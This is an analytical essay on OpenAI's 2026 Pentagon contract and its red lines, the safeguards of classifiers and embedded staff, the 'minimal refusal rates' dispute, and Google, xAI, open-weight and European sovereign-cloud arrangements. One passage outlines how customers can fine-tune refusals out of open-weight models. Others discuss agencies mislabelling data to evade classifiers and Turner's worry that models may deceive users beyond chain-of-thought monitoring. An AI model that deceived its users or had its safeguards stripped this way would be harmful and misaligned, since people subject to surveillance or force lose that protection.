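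| Red line | Contract wording published on 28 February | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" | Monitoring that the cited laws allow |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
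| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put it more simply in a memo the day before the deal, writing that AI should not be used for "mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The passage Axios quoted made no exception for lawful uses.

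The contract's limits mostly repeat existing rules, so their main effect is to make illegal use a breach of contract as well, which gives OpenAI grounds to object that it might otherwise lack. The original wording did not restrict legal surveillance, the concern that led Anthropic to refuse a lawful-use term.

OpenAI said that the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract made this explicit. Fortune (2026) reported that legal and policy experts saw a possible gap, because it is unclear how far the law restricts large-scale analysis of Americans' data. Someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI executive, whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale under the contract. She replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept (2026) called her answer false, at least under the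 Pentagon's own interpretation of the law, citing a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

Mulligan's mistake may explain how OpenAI came to accept the wording. If its negotiators believed that the law already banned the bulk use of purchased data, a promise to obey the law would have looked like a real limit. Rozenshtein, the law professor who had criticised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, told The Intercept that OpenAI might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon, or might have known that the red lines were "fake" and wanted "some PR coverage".

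### The amendment of 2 March

After several days of criticism, Altman went back to Emil Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman told employees that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on the Friday and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

On 2 March, OpenAI published two new sentences. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

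The second sentence closes much of the gap in the first version, which mentioned only "private information". Axios noted that the earlier wording would have allowed the use of location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. The second sentence also gives OpenAI something close to what the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. According to thezvi, the Pentagon was ready to compromise on most other points at the end of its talks with Anthropic, but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans.

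Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thought the new language went beyond current law if both sides applied it in good faith. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he then played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer trying to get around it. In that role, he argued that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the clause cites, and that it covers intercepting communications, so searching records the government has bought would not count. He also argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply following someone over time, so a single query about who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight would be neither.

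The argument about "surveillance" is weaker than the one about single queries, because the clause expressly covers purchased data and a court would hesitate to adopt a reading that made those words nearly useless. Under the single-query argument, an agency could run thousands of unconnected searches, each with a different target, and claim that it had tracked nobody. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another loophole, since an analyst investigating a foreign target may collect a good deal of information about Americans without intending to.

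The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services under the deal. OpenAI reported this assurance alongside the new clauses, not as part of them. The exclusion's scope depends on what counts as an intelligence agency, and it doesn't obviously cover intelligence staff elsewhere in the military. The journalist Jack Poulson found that OpenAI had an active contract with US Cyber Command when the company published the assurance. That contract doesn't contradict the assurance, because Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, although one officer has led both it and the NSA. HigherGov, a site that compiles procurement records, lists the contract as "AI platform training" worth up to $3.5 million.

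Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the new language but not yet signed it. OpenAI has since described it as part of the agreement. The Intercept has described contract documents from its records lawsuit, the latest dated 27 February, before the amendment.

### If the law or Pentagon policy changes

OpenAI maintains that later changes can't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published wording supports this in only one place, where it cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, by its date of 25 January 2023. But that citation is part of a requirement to test AI before deploying it in such weapons. The limit on directing weapons applies wherever "Department policy requires human control", and gives no date for that policy, so Hegseth could arguably narrow the limit by rewriting the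 policy.

The surveillance clauses also refer to rules that can change. They cite the National Security Act of 1947 and FISA of 1978, both of which Congress has amended since passing them in those years. A president can change Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work, without Congress. The contract also refers to "applicable" Pentagon directives, which would normally mean those in force when someone uses the model.

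According to thezvi, almost all the legal opinions on the question held that OpenAI was mistaken, though he saw a case for its reading of the weapons directive. OpenAI may have an unpublished clause that fixes all these rules as they stood in February. Without one, the sentence on purchased data is the most durable limit, because it prohibits the conduct directly instead of relying on a law that forbids it.

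### What a classifier can tell about purpose

In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei attacked OpenAI's safety stack. He argued that a model lacks the information to determine whether a person will review its answer, whether the data it is given concerns Americans or foreigners, and whether customers agreed to share that data or a broker sold it. He rated such safeguards in military use as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", according to The Decoder. Amodei was writing about a competitor that had just taken his company's place, and Fortune (2026) reported that he apologised for the memo. His percentages are a guess, but his argument about missing information is sound and also applies to classifiers.

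Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones were at two addresses on the same night. If the coordinates are in Ohio, a classifier could detect that and block the request, but it couldn't determine whether the phones belonged to visiting foreign agents or whether a court had approved the search. Weapons uses are even harder to classify, because a request to rank ten vehicles by military value looks the same whether an officer studies the list or a program sends it straight to a drone.

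More context would make violations easier to detect. The Pentagon could require each application to label where its data came from and what happens to the answer, and OpenAI could write classifiers to check the labels. Software that looked across many requests might also detect answers going out too fast for anyone to read. These checks would catch careless users and badly designed systems, but an agency that meant to break the rules could mislabel the data.

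OpenAI claims full control over the stack, but the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, so OpenAI could breach the agreement if its classifiers block a lawful request. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that a developer bound by a lawful-use term couldn't design its safeguards to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests unless the contract separately prohibited the use. If they were right, the March amendment gives OpenAI grounds to block bulk searches of purchased data on Americans. The limits on weapons and automated decisions got no such amendment, so classifiers could enforce them only to the extent that existing law and policy already impose them.

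OpenAI publicly claims to run and update classifiers that can block the model's answers to officers. Its control is probably weaker than that sounds, since someone inside the secret network has to install each update, and the Pentagon probably approves it first. If OpenAI's control is as strong as it sounds, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a power that it feared Anthropic had. Michael had called Anthropic dangerous because it might alter Claude during an operation, which the evidence in court showed it couldn't do.

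Even so, a classifier that can block would be an improvement on what Anthropic had. OpenAI said that other labs, unlike OpenAI, had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. thezvi argued that this was unfair to Anthropic, because Claude Gov had trained refusals, classifiers and engineers on site. But Anthropic said in sworn evidence that its monitoring program couldn't stop a request.

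### What cleared staff may report

Unlike a classifier, an OpenAI engineer who helps a unit build a tool can ask where its data comes from and whether anyone reviews the results. Having such staff in the network could be the most useful of the four protections, but OpenAI has explained it least. It hasn't published how many people it sends, which records they can open or whether they can halt a use they think is forbidden. "In the loop" can't mean that they approve each request, because there would be far too many.

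Under the amended contract of 27 February, OpenAI's engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and they can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Their job is to make the customer's project succeed, so reporting the customer would be awkward, especially after months on the same team. The cleared safety researchers may be better placed to do so, if they have access to the records and don't depend on the unit's goodwill.

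Secrecy also limits whom the engineer can tell. Even with a clearance, the engineer can't tell an uncleared manager about a secret operation, and can tell a cleared colleague only if that colleague needs the information for work. The engineer could report a suspected crime to the Pentagon's inspector general. If a use is lawful but crosses one of OpenAI's red lines, the natural person to tell is someone at OpenAI with the right clearance and the authority to act. OpenAI hasn't said whether the contract guarantees that the engineer can report to such a person.

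Anthropic's experience suggests that having staff on classified networks doesn't guarantee that the people who run a company find out what its model did. Anthropic too had engineers on these networks, and thezvi reports that they could monitor queries. Yet when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept.

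OpenAI has described its oversight role inconsistently. In a letter to Amnesty International in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "embedded staff will provide oversight" and help to identify emerging risks. By August, OpenAI was saying in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it", and that authorised agencies and oversight bodies decide whether the government's conduct is lawful. The statements are consistent if the staff oversee only the model's behaviour. But the surveillance red line concerns what the government does with the model, so nobody can check compliance with it without assessing the government's conduct.

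### Whether a model in the cloud can direct a weapon

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device, so a cloud-only agreement rules such weapons out. This makes some engineering sense, because jamming may cut a drone's connection to a distant data centre, and the drone has to wait for each answer. For the same reasons, few designers would let a cloud-hosted language model steer a missile in its last seconds.

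A model in the cloud could still direct a weapon without steering it. It could study images, choose a target and send the coordinates over a military network to a drone whose own software flies there and attacks. If nobody reviewed the choice, the weapon would be autonomous in the sense that worried Anthropic, and OpenAI's model would have made the most important decision while running in a data centre. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the distinction between cloud and edge didn't matter, because a model used with weapons would be in the cloud anyway.

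OpenAI's models were to turn spoken commands into digital instructions in a Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI said the work was within its usage policy. Translating a commander's order is very different from choosing a target, and the article doesn't establish where the model runs. But it does show that a language model can be useful in a weapons system without flying the drones.

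The cloud-only rule is valuable mainly because it keeps OpenAI's other safeguards in place. In a data centre, every request can pass through the safety stack, and an operator can cut off access. On a captured drone or a laptop in a command post, the model's training would be the only safeguard left. The rule therefore makes a ban on autonomous weapons easier to enforce but doesn't replace one.

OpenAI's later policy makes the scope of that ban less certain. In July, OpenAI published principles for national security work under which targeting is "not categorically disallowed". People must exercise "appropriate human judgment" over force, but they needn't approve each action. They can decide in advance what kinds of target a system may attack, where and for how long. Systems that automate much of the targeting process get "heightened scrutiny". A weapon that picks and attacks targets within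 those bounds is fully autonomous by Amodei's definition, and OpenAI's principles don't rule out supporting it.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the principles cover the existing Pentagon agreement and are consistent with the contract's restrictions. The announcement restates the contract's restriction on autonomous weapons as a flat ban on directing them, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated that version in late November. That wording makes the limit sound stricter than it is in either the contract's published text or the principles.

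### What OpenAI can do after a breach

OpenAI says that if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract, we could terminate it". Not every US government contract gives the supplier that right. Under the standard disputes clause, a supplier usually has to keep working while a dispute is resolved. According to HigherGov, OpenAI's deal is an "other transaction agreement", a form used for prototypes in which the parties can negotiate these terms themselves. OpenAI may well have obtained a right to terminate, but it hasn't published the clause.

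OpenAI has described milder steps elsewhere. In the letter to Amnesty, it promised to "work with the Department to remediate" any forbidden use that it found. Under the July principles, it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment" with the partner. OpenAI would therefore probably respond to a first or minor breach by talking to the Department. That is sensible when a unit has misunderstood the rules, but less useful when the Pentagon's leaders have approved the project and their lawyers consider it legal, because they would deny that there was anything to remedy.

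Termination would also be a drastic step. The contract covers the whole military, so ending it over one surveillance programme would also take the models away from medical planners and supply officers. OpenAI would need help from the cloud operator's cleared staff or the Pentagon to shut the models down. It would also have in mind what happened to Anthropic after it refused new terms, and withdrawing a system in use is a bigger provocation than that.

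A right to suspend a single application or office would give OpenAI a more credible threat, since using it would not risk the whole relationship. OpenAI might be able to do this in practice by blocking a category of request, because it controls the safety stack. No one has tested whether the Pentagon would tolerate that.

### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

In September 2026, The Intercept reported on contract documents obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One, a version of OpenAI's 2025 contract with the modification number P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a separate document signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February showed that OpenAI agreed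 that day to an expanded P00003.

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the final contract didn't include it.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed, final version. Within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

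There are good reasons to doubt the denial. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of those it received was marked as a draft, and the government's lawyer had vouched for this one. The Pentagon's last statement would also be true if the phrase had been in force from 6 February until a new version replaced it on 27 February. But OpenAI's denial is broader. Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language, which would be a considerable risk if a signed copy could prove him wrong. Government offices do sometimes release the wrong file, and the signature of 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003, but not which one.

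The 27 February version doesn't settle the matter, because the government blacked out all the text in its section on mission models, which has the same heading. The evidence does establish that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, because OpenAI's own explanation depends on that request.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also mean, more mildly, removing refusals that get in the way of military work. The public ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and an air force that had bought the model for planning would consider that a fault. The definition doesn't distinguish such refusals from refusals to help track Americans. If OpenAI did train both out of a model, the company's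 classifiers and staff would have to catch everything the model would otherwise have refused.

### Whether anyone outside can check

OpenAI defends its approach on the grounds that a usage policy is weak on its own, as the Anthropic lawsuit showed. A classifier can act before an answer reaches the user, and a cleared engineer can notice problems that a policy team in San Francisco would not. If OpenAI's safeguards work as described, they are stronger than Anthropic's were.

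Critics reply that the public has no evidence for this beyond OpenAI's own statements. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the 27 February contract. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so the comparison doesn't yet favour OpenAI. Khlaaf also objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. OpenAI's public statements on the deal give no figures for blocked requests and mention no outside test of the safeguards. In its July principles, OpenAI accepted that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, which is hard to reconcile with its February claim that it could verify compliance independently.

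Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. A list of blocked requests could reveal military plans, and details of the classifiers could help someone evade them. But OpenAI has already published the clauses on permitted uses without apparent harm. It could ask the Pentagon to let it also publish the clauses on ending the contract, on who approves changes to the safety stack and on what its staff may report, since none of those would identify an operation.

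Officials with security clearances could check the rest. In August, OpenAI offered government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and planned to help them test tools for examining the records behind AI-assisted decisions. The oversight bodies would keep the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials would see them. OpenAI didn't commit to starting with its own models at the Pentagon.

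## Google, xAI and open-weight models on military networks

OpenAI's agreement grew out of one of four prototype contracts that the Pentagon awarded in the summer of 2025. The others went to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the four together on 14 July (CDAO, 2025). Each was worth up to $200 million, but Poulson found that the Pentagon had formally committed only $2 million under OpenAI's contract.

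### What the 2025 contracts asked of developers

All four contracts contain the same provision on sharing information, according to documents The Intercept obtained in its lawsuit. The Pentagon may brief the developers on military missions and threats, and may share its plans for adopting AI and test data drawn from its own tasks. The developers brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy staff also join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a scenario. Google took on further tasks, including seminars on responsible AI and briefings on how adversaries use the technology.

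The developers must also give the Pentagon "risk forecasting", predictions of what could go wrong with their own next models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have contained little evidence and tended to emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. But a company knows more than anyone else about its unreleased models, so the Pentagon has reason to want the forecasts even if it needs someone independent to check them. Khlaaf doubted there would be time for such checks, saying in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than these contracts allowed.

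A developer could learn a good deal from these exchanges about what the military wants from its model. None of the provisions The Intercept described gives the developer records of how the military then uses the model, though the government blacked out much of the text.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS for its classified networks, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Oracle (2026) announced its own agreement in a release dated the same day, and the Pentagon later added Oracle to its list. Of the eight companies, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly provide clouds, while Nvidia and Reflection are included for models whose weights anyone can download.

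The Pentagon hasn't published the agreements. Its announcement describes the permitted use only as "lawful operational use", and Oracle's describes it as "lawful use". Emil Michael described the deals more broadly, as the companies stating that they support the military "for all lawful use cases". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to terms similar to Google's. That can be true only of the general permission, because OpenAI and Google appear to have agreed to very different terms on control of safeguards.

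The public therefore doesn't know what exceptions each company obtained, whether any company may withdraw a model, or whether the Pentagon must report misuse. Several companies have said that the military won't use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to TechSpot, the Pentagon has answered that such uses would be illegal and urged the companies to trust its oversight. That answer is a poor substitute for a contract term, because the government can lawfully buy bulk data on Americans and the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons, as The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* points out.

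### Google's limits and the missing veto

Google signed its classified agreement on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the deal. A Google spokesperson said the company had amended its existing contract and would provide access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

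Most of what is known about the terms of Google's deal with the Pentagon comes from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the deal. Reuters repeated the contract language but could not verify it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a separate source who confirmed the central term, "all lawful use".

In the reported text, the parties agree that mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, are not what the system is for, and that it "should not" be put to such uses. The sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not" has no legal weight. On that reading, the clause expresses Google's disapproval of such uses, but they wouldn't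 breach the contract. OpenAI's amended surveillance clause uses "shall not", the usual wording for creating a duty.

The end of the sentence weakens it further. It may apply to both uses, in which case even mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable with "appropriate" oversight. The word "appropriate" is also undefined. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, noted that such oversight doesn't necessarily require a person to act between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human operator have at least five seconds to think, because with less time the operator may approve whatever the machine proposes. Google's reported terms set no such minimum.

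Google may have initially asked for stricter terms. In mid-April, *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) relayed press reports that Google had proposed to bar domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without "a human in the loop". If those reports were exact, Google made concessions in the last two weeks of the talks, but they may have been loose paraphrases of the sentence it eventually signed.

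The agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google could still argue that the word "lawful" excludes illegal operations from this clause, but it would have to find out about such an operation and then persuade someone that the government's lawyers had misjudged its legality.

Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Some requests would be sensible, since a filter that blocks descriptions of chemical attacks would hinder the officers who defend against them. But the published accounts don't mention any filter that Google may insist on keeping. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safeguards, whereas Google may have to remove its classifiers if the government no longer wants them. The reported clause doesn't mention retraining the model, so the Pentagon may find it harder to remove the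 refusals trained into Gemini.

### Google's case for signing

Google told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that offering its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. It cited logistics, translation and cybersecurity as example uses. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has defended working with governments, arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that democratic values may not prevail. He says Google's principle is that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

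Turner (2026) argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google can't weigh the harms of uses it never hears about. He resigned as a research scientist there over the deal. More than 600 employees made the same point in a letter to Google's chief executive the day Google signed the deal, and asked him to refuse all classified work.

Google's internal ethics review has worked when there was a specific project to consider. In February, Google withdrew from the Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, officially for lack of resources. According to Turner, Bloomberg News saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Under a contract for any lawful use, the Pentagon can begin a similar project with Gemini without sending Google a proposal to review.

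Turner had drafted an alternative and sent it to Hassabis. It would have required human control over each attack and barred the use of AI to profile people in bulk. An auditor acceptable to both sides would have checked compliance. If a customer insisted on all lawful uses, Google would have asked to read the legal memoranda that justified them. Reading the memoranda would be useful even without the other terms, because a company could learn how the government interprets the law before the model is in use. The Pentagon would also have to show a supplier some of its most sensitive legal advice. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused these terms, but thinks Google could then have walked away.

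Google was in a weak position to bargain. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. Google may have accepted looser terms than OpenAI partly to show that it wouldn't drop another. Staff have continued to object, and two more DeepMind researchers left in October (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

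### Gemini without a link to Google

Managers at Google reassured staff that the Pentagon would get "only API access". On a commercial service, API access would let Google scan each request. Turner doubts that a commander would send mission details to Google. He guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's secure network, where they process requests and send nothing back to Google.

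Google's air-gapped Distributed Cloud, which can run Gemini, fits this guess because the model runs on racks at the customer's site and any logs stay there. But Google also has large data centres, and when it won the 2025 contract, Google Cloud offered the Pentagon its AI chips and its infrastructure across the continental United States. Google's April statement mentions access "including on Google infrastructure", which could describe either arrangement.

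Google could disconnect an application to stop a forbidden use only if its own staff ran the system and the contract allowed it.

Google's duty to adjust filters also depends on who can change the settings. If the military's administrators can do it themselves, they hardly need Google. Otherwise they have to ask Google for a new configuration, and Google would learn from the request which kind of content the military no longer wants blocked. That might be more than Google learns from the deployment in any other way.

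Turner also warns that a model could deceive its users even if officers follow the rules. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. Google can't read it on an isolated network, and Turner expects that by default nobody there will be trained to do so. He doesn't want Google's engineers reading military secrets, so he hopes the armed forces will develop the skill themselves, with help from the government's AI testing centre.

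### What is known of xAI's terms

Much less is publicly known about xAI. Axios reported in February that xAI was negotiating with the Pentagon at the same time as OpenAI and Google (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). According to TechSpot, SpaceX had a preliminary agreement before the May announcement. The Intercept was still waiting to receive xAI's agreement on classified networks, and the company didn't answer its questions.

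No limits on the Pentagon's use of xAI's Grok appear to be public. The contract may still contain limits, since Google's became known only through a leak. But Google and OpenAI have told the public which uses they oppose, so employees and journalists can hold them to those positions. If xAI accepted the general permission without exceptions, as Fortune's comparison suggests, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies limit what an officer may do with Grok. It is also unclear whether SpaceX can see requests from classified networks or change Grok's filters there.

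### Models the customer can retrain

Nvidia develops a family of models called Nemotron and releases their weights. Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, also plans to release open-weight models but had not yet done so when the Pentagon announced its agreement. Customers hold a complete copy of an open-weight model and can alter it, so the developer cannot rely even on trained refusals, which remain in a closed model on an isolated network.

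Engineers can remove a model's refusals by collecting requests it declines, writing the answers they want, and training it further on these examples until it complies. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. The Pentagon or an integrator such as Palantir could do it entirely inside a secret network, and Nvidia would have no way of noticing. Nvidia can attach conditions to its licence, but it has no logs that would show a violation and no account to suspend. It can stop publishing new versions, but the old ones would still work.

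Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". Outsiders can examine an open model and may find flaws its developer missed, and customers don't have to take the developer's word for how it behaves. The argument is especially strong for the Pentagon after its dispute with Anthropic. With Nvidia's Nemotron, the military can study one version for as long as it likes, remove unwanted refusals itself, and keep using the model even if Nvidia objects to the operation.

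An inspector with a model's complete weights might still miss the kind of hidden sabotage that Michael feared from Anthropic, because researchers can only partly interpret the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Much of the practical checking consists of prompting the model and reading its answers, which the Pentagon can also do with a closed model. If the developer has published the weights, a foreign intelligence service can download the same model and look for prompts that make it fail.

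Huang's argument is also about the safety of the model's owner. If an agency wants to reconstruct an Ohio resident's movements, its ability to inspect the model doesn't help the resident, who also loses the chance that the model will refuse. Only the law, the agency's own rules and the conscience of the people who run the system still protect the resident.

It isn't clear how much the Pentagon will rely on these open-weight models. Nvidia designed Nemotron for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and the military may prefer closed models for work that needs the highest ability. Even so, an open-weight model that is good enough for a task weakens the bargaining position of any developer that refuses to permit that task, because the Pentagon can use the open-weight model without anyone's permission.

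### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff who use AI do so on GenAI.mil, outside the classified networks. The Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, the latter under the name Starshield AI, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Both additions are approved for Impact Level 5, and the Pentagon expects them to help with planning, policy papers, logistics and market research.

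The number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly from the 1.3 million announced in May, then levelled off. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million on 2 July, and two months later the count was "more than 1.7 million", out of more than 3 million personnel. These figures include everyone who has used the platform at least once, so they don't show how many people rely on it.

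Officials disagree about how useful GenAI.mil is. One told Vincent that he won't look at his team's work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another said that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. He complained that GenAI.mil had no API and that he couldn't build agents or connect it to his inbox. According to the War Department release, users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by May, so he may have meant agents that can act in other programs, or his office may not have had the feature.

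The lack of an API makes the platform less productive but also makes some kinds of misuse harder. A person who has to type each request or upload each file can't easily run searches on thousands of people or feed a model's answers straight into a weapon. Google's classified agreement includes API access, so software there can do both without a person entering each request.

It is unclear who reviews prompts on GenAI.mil for misuse. The Pentagon could do it easily, because its login system generally identifies each user. Google could technically monitor more here than on an air-gapped network, since it runs both the model and the cloud, but its contract may not allow it to read what staff write. OpenAI and SpaceX would need whoever hosts their models to give them access to the logs. If none of the three companies gets the logs, the Pentagon is supervising itself on GenAI.mil, as it does on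 more secret AI platforms, even though the case for excluding developers' reviewers is weakest on its least secret one.

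## American models in Europe's sovereign clouds

The Pentagon isolates its secret networks mainly to keep out foreign spies, and it trusts cleared Americans working for American companies to run them. A European ministry that uses an American model has a different worry, because its supplier must obey the US government. That government could make the supplier hand over the ministry's data or forbid it to serve the ministry.

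The main fear about data is the Cloud Act of 2018. An American company that receives a valid order under US law, such as a search warrant, must hand over data in its possession, custody or control, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. Because storing data in Europe is not enough, a sovereign cloud also tries to put it beyond the company's reach, through European owners, European staff or encryption keys that the company doesn't hold.

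None of this would keep a ministry's AI service running if Washington barred the supplier from dealing with it. Even a ministry that encrypted everything it stored could lose the service overnight. In a survey by the German industry association Bitkom, 73% of companies were concerned about relying on American technology, up from 38% in 2024, according to PCtipp's *Microsoft erweitert sein Angebot für digitale Souveränität*.

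### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague gave Europeans a concrete example. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. *Life under sanctions* recounts that Trump responded on 6 February 2025 with an executive order sanctioning the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that the order barred American companies from providing services to him.

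On 15 May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. The agency's sources were court staff, according to an extract on the Nexa mailing list (2025), and Microsoft hadn't replied to its request for comment.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said the company's measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC", according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine reported that Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Microsoft told Satariano and Smialek that it had consulted the court before suspending the account and had since changed its policy.

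Smith's denial is compatible with Khan losing his account, because Smith was talking about the court as a whole. It is less clear who made the final decision. The court may have agreed to give up one account to protect the rest, but that is a guess.

An official of an international court lost his mailbox because of a US sanctions order. Heise's *Criminal Court* quoted critics who said that Europe urgently needed alternatives. The rest of the court kept its services, so sanctions on one person need not shut down an institution, though sanctions on the institution itself could.

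Khan's bank accounts in Britain were blocked too, according to the Associated Press. European suppliers may also cut off a sanctioned customer, because companies outside the United States may follow American sanctions to protect their business in the United States.

### OpenAI for Germany

In September 2025, OpenAI and the German business-software company SAP announced a service called OpenAI for Germany. OpenAI (2025) expected "millions of public sector employees" to use it for tasks such as managing records and analysing administrative data. SAP planned to expand its computing capacity in Germany to 4,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

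The partners planned to launch in 2026, but no launch announcement had appeared by late November. Many customers may also be at an early stage of adopting the underlying cloud. SVA, a reseller, describes it as "currently being evaluated" by ministries, state administrations and other public institutions.

That cloud belongs to Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary. Delos runs Microsoft's Azure software in German data centres, under German law and with security-vetted German staff, according to a partner's press release, Mittelstand Cafe's *BCC ist Delos-Cloud-Partner für sichere Migration und Governance* (2026). BTW Media reports that some of the staff were to come from Arvato Systems, an IT contractor, and run Delos services from an operations centre near Gütersloh.

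If Microsoft and OpenAI have no access to this cloud, they should have no prompts from it to hand over in response to an American order. SAP's position is less clear. It does a great deal of business in the United States, so an American court might claim authority over it, and Khan's experience with British banks suggests that SAP might feel pressure to respect sanctions.

The partners didn't name any models in their announcement, or explain whose usage policy would apply, who would look for abuse, or whether OpenAI could suspend a customer. The design suggests that Delos would hold the prompts and logs and do any monitoring. OpenAI may have negotiated some rights, since it is a named partner here, whereas Microsoft's US government customers deal only with Microsoft. But it would probably need Delos's staff to enforce them. SAP has good reason to refuse OpenAI a remote off switch, because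 American officials could order OpenAI to use it.

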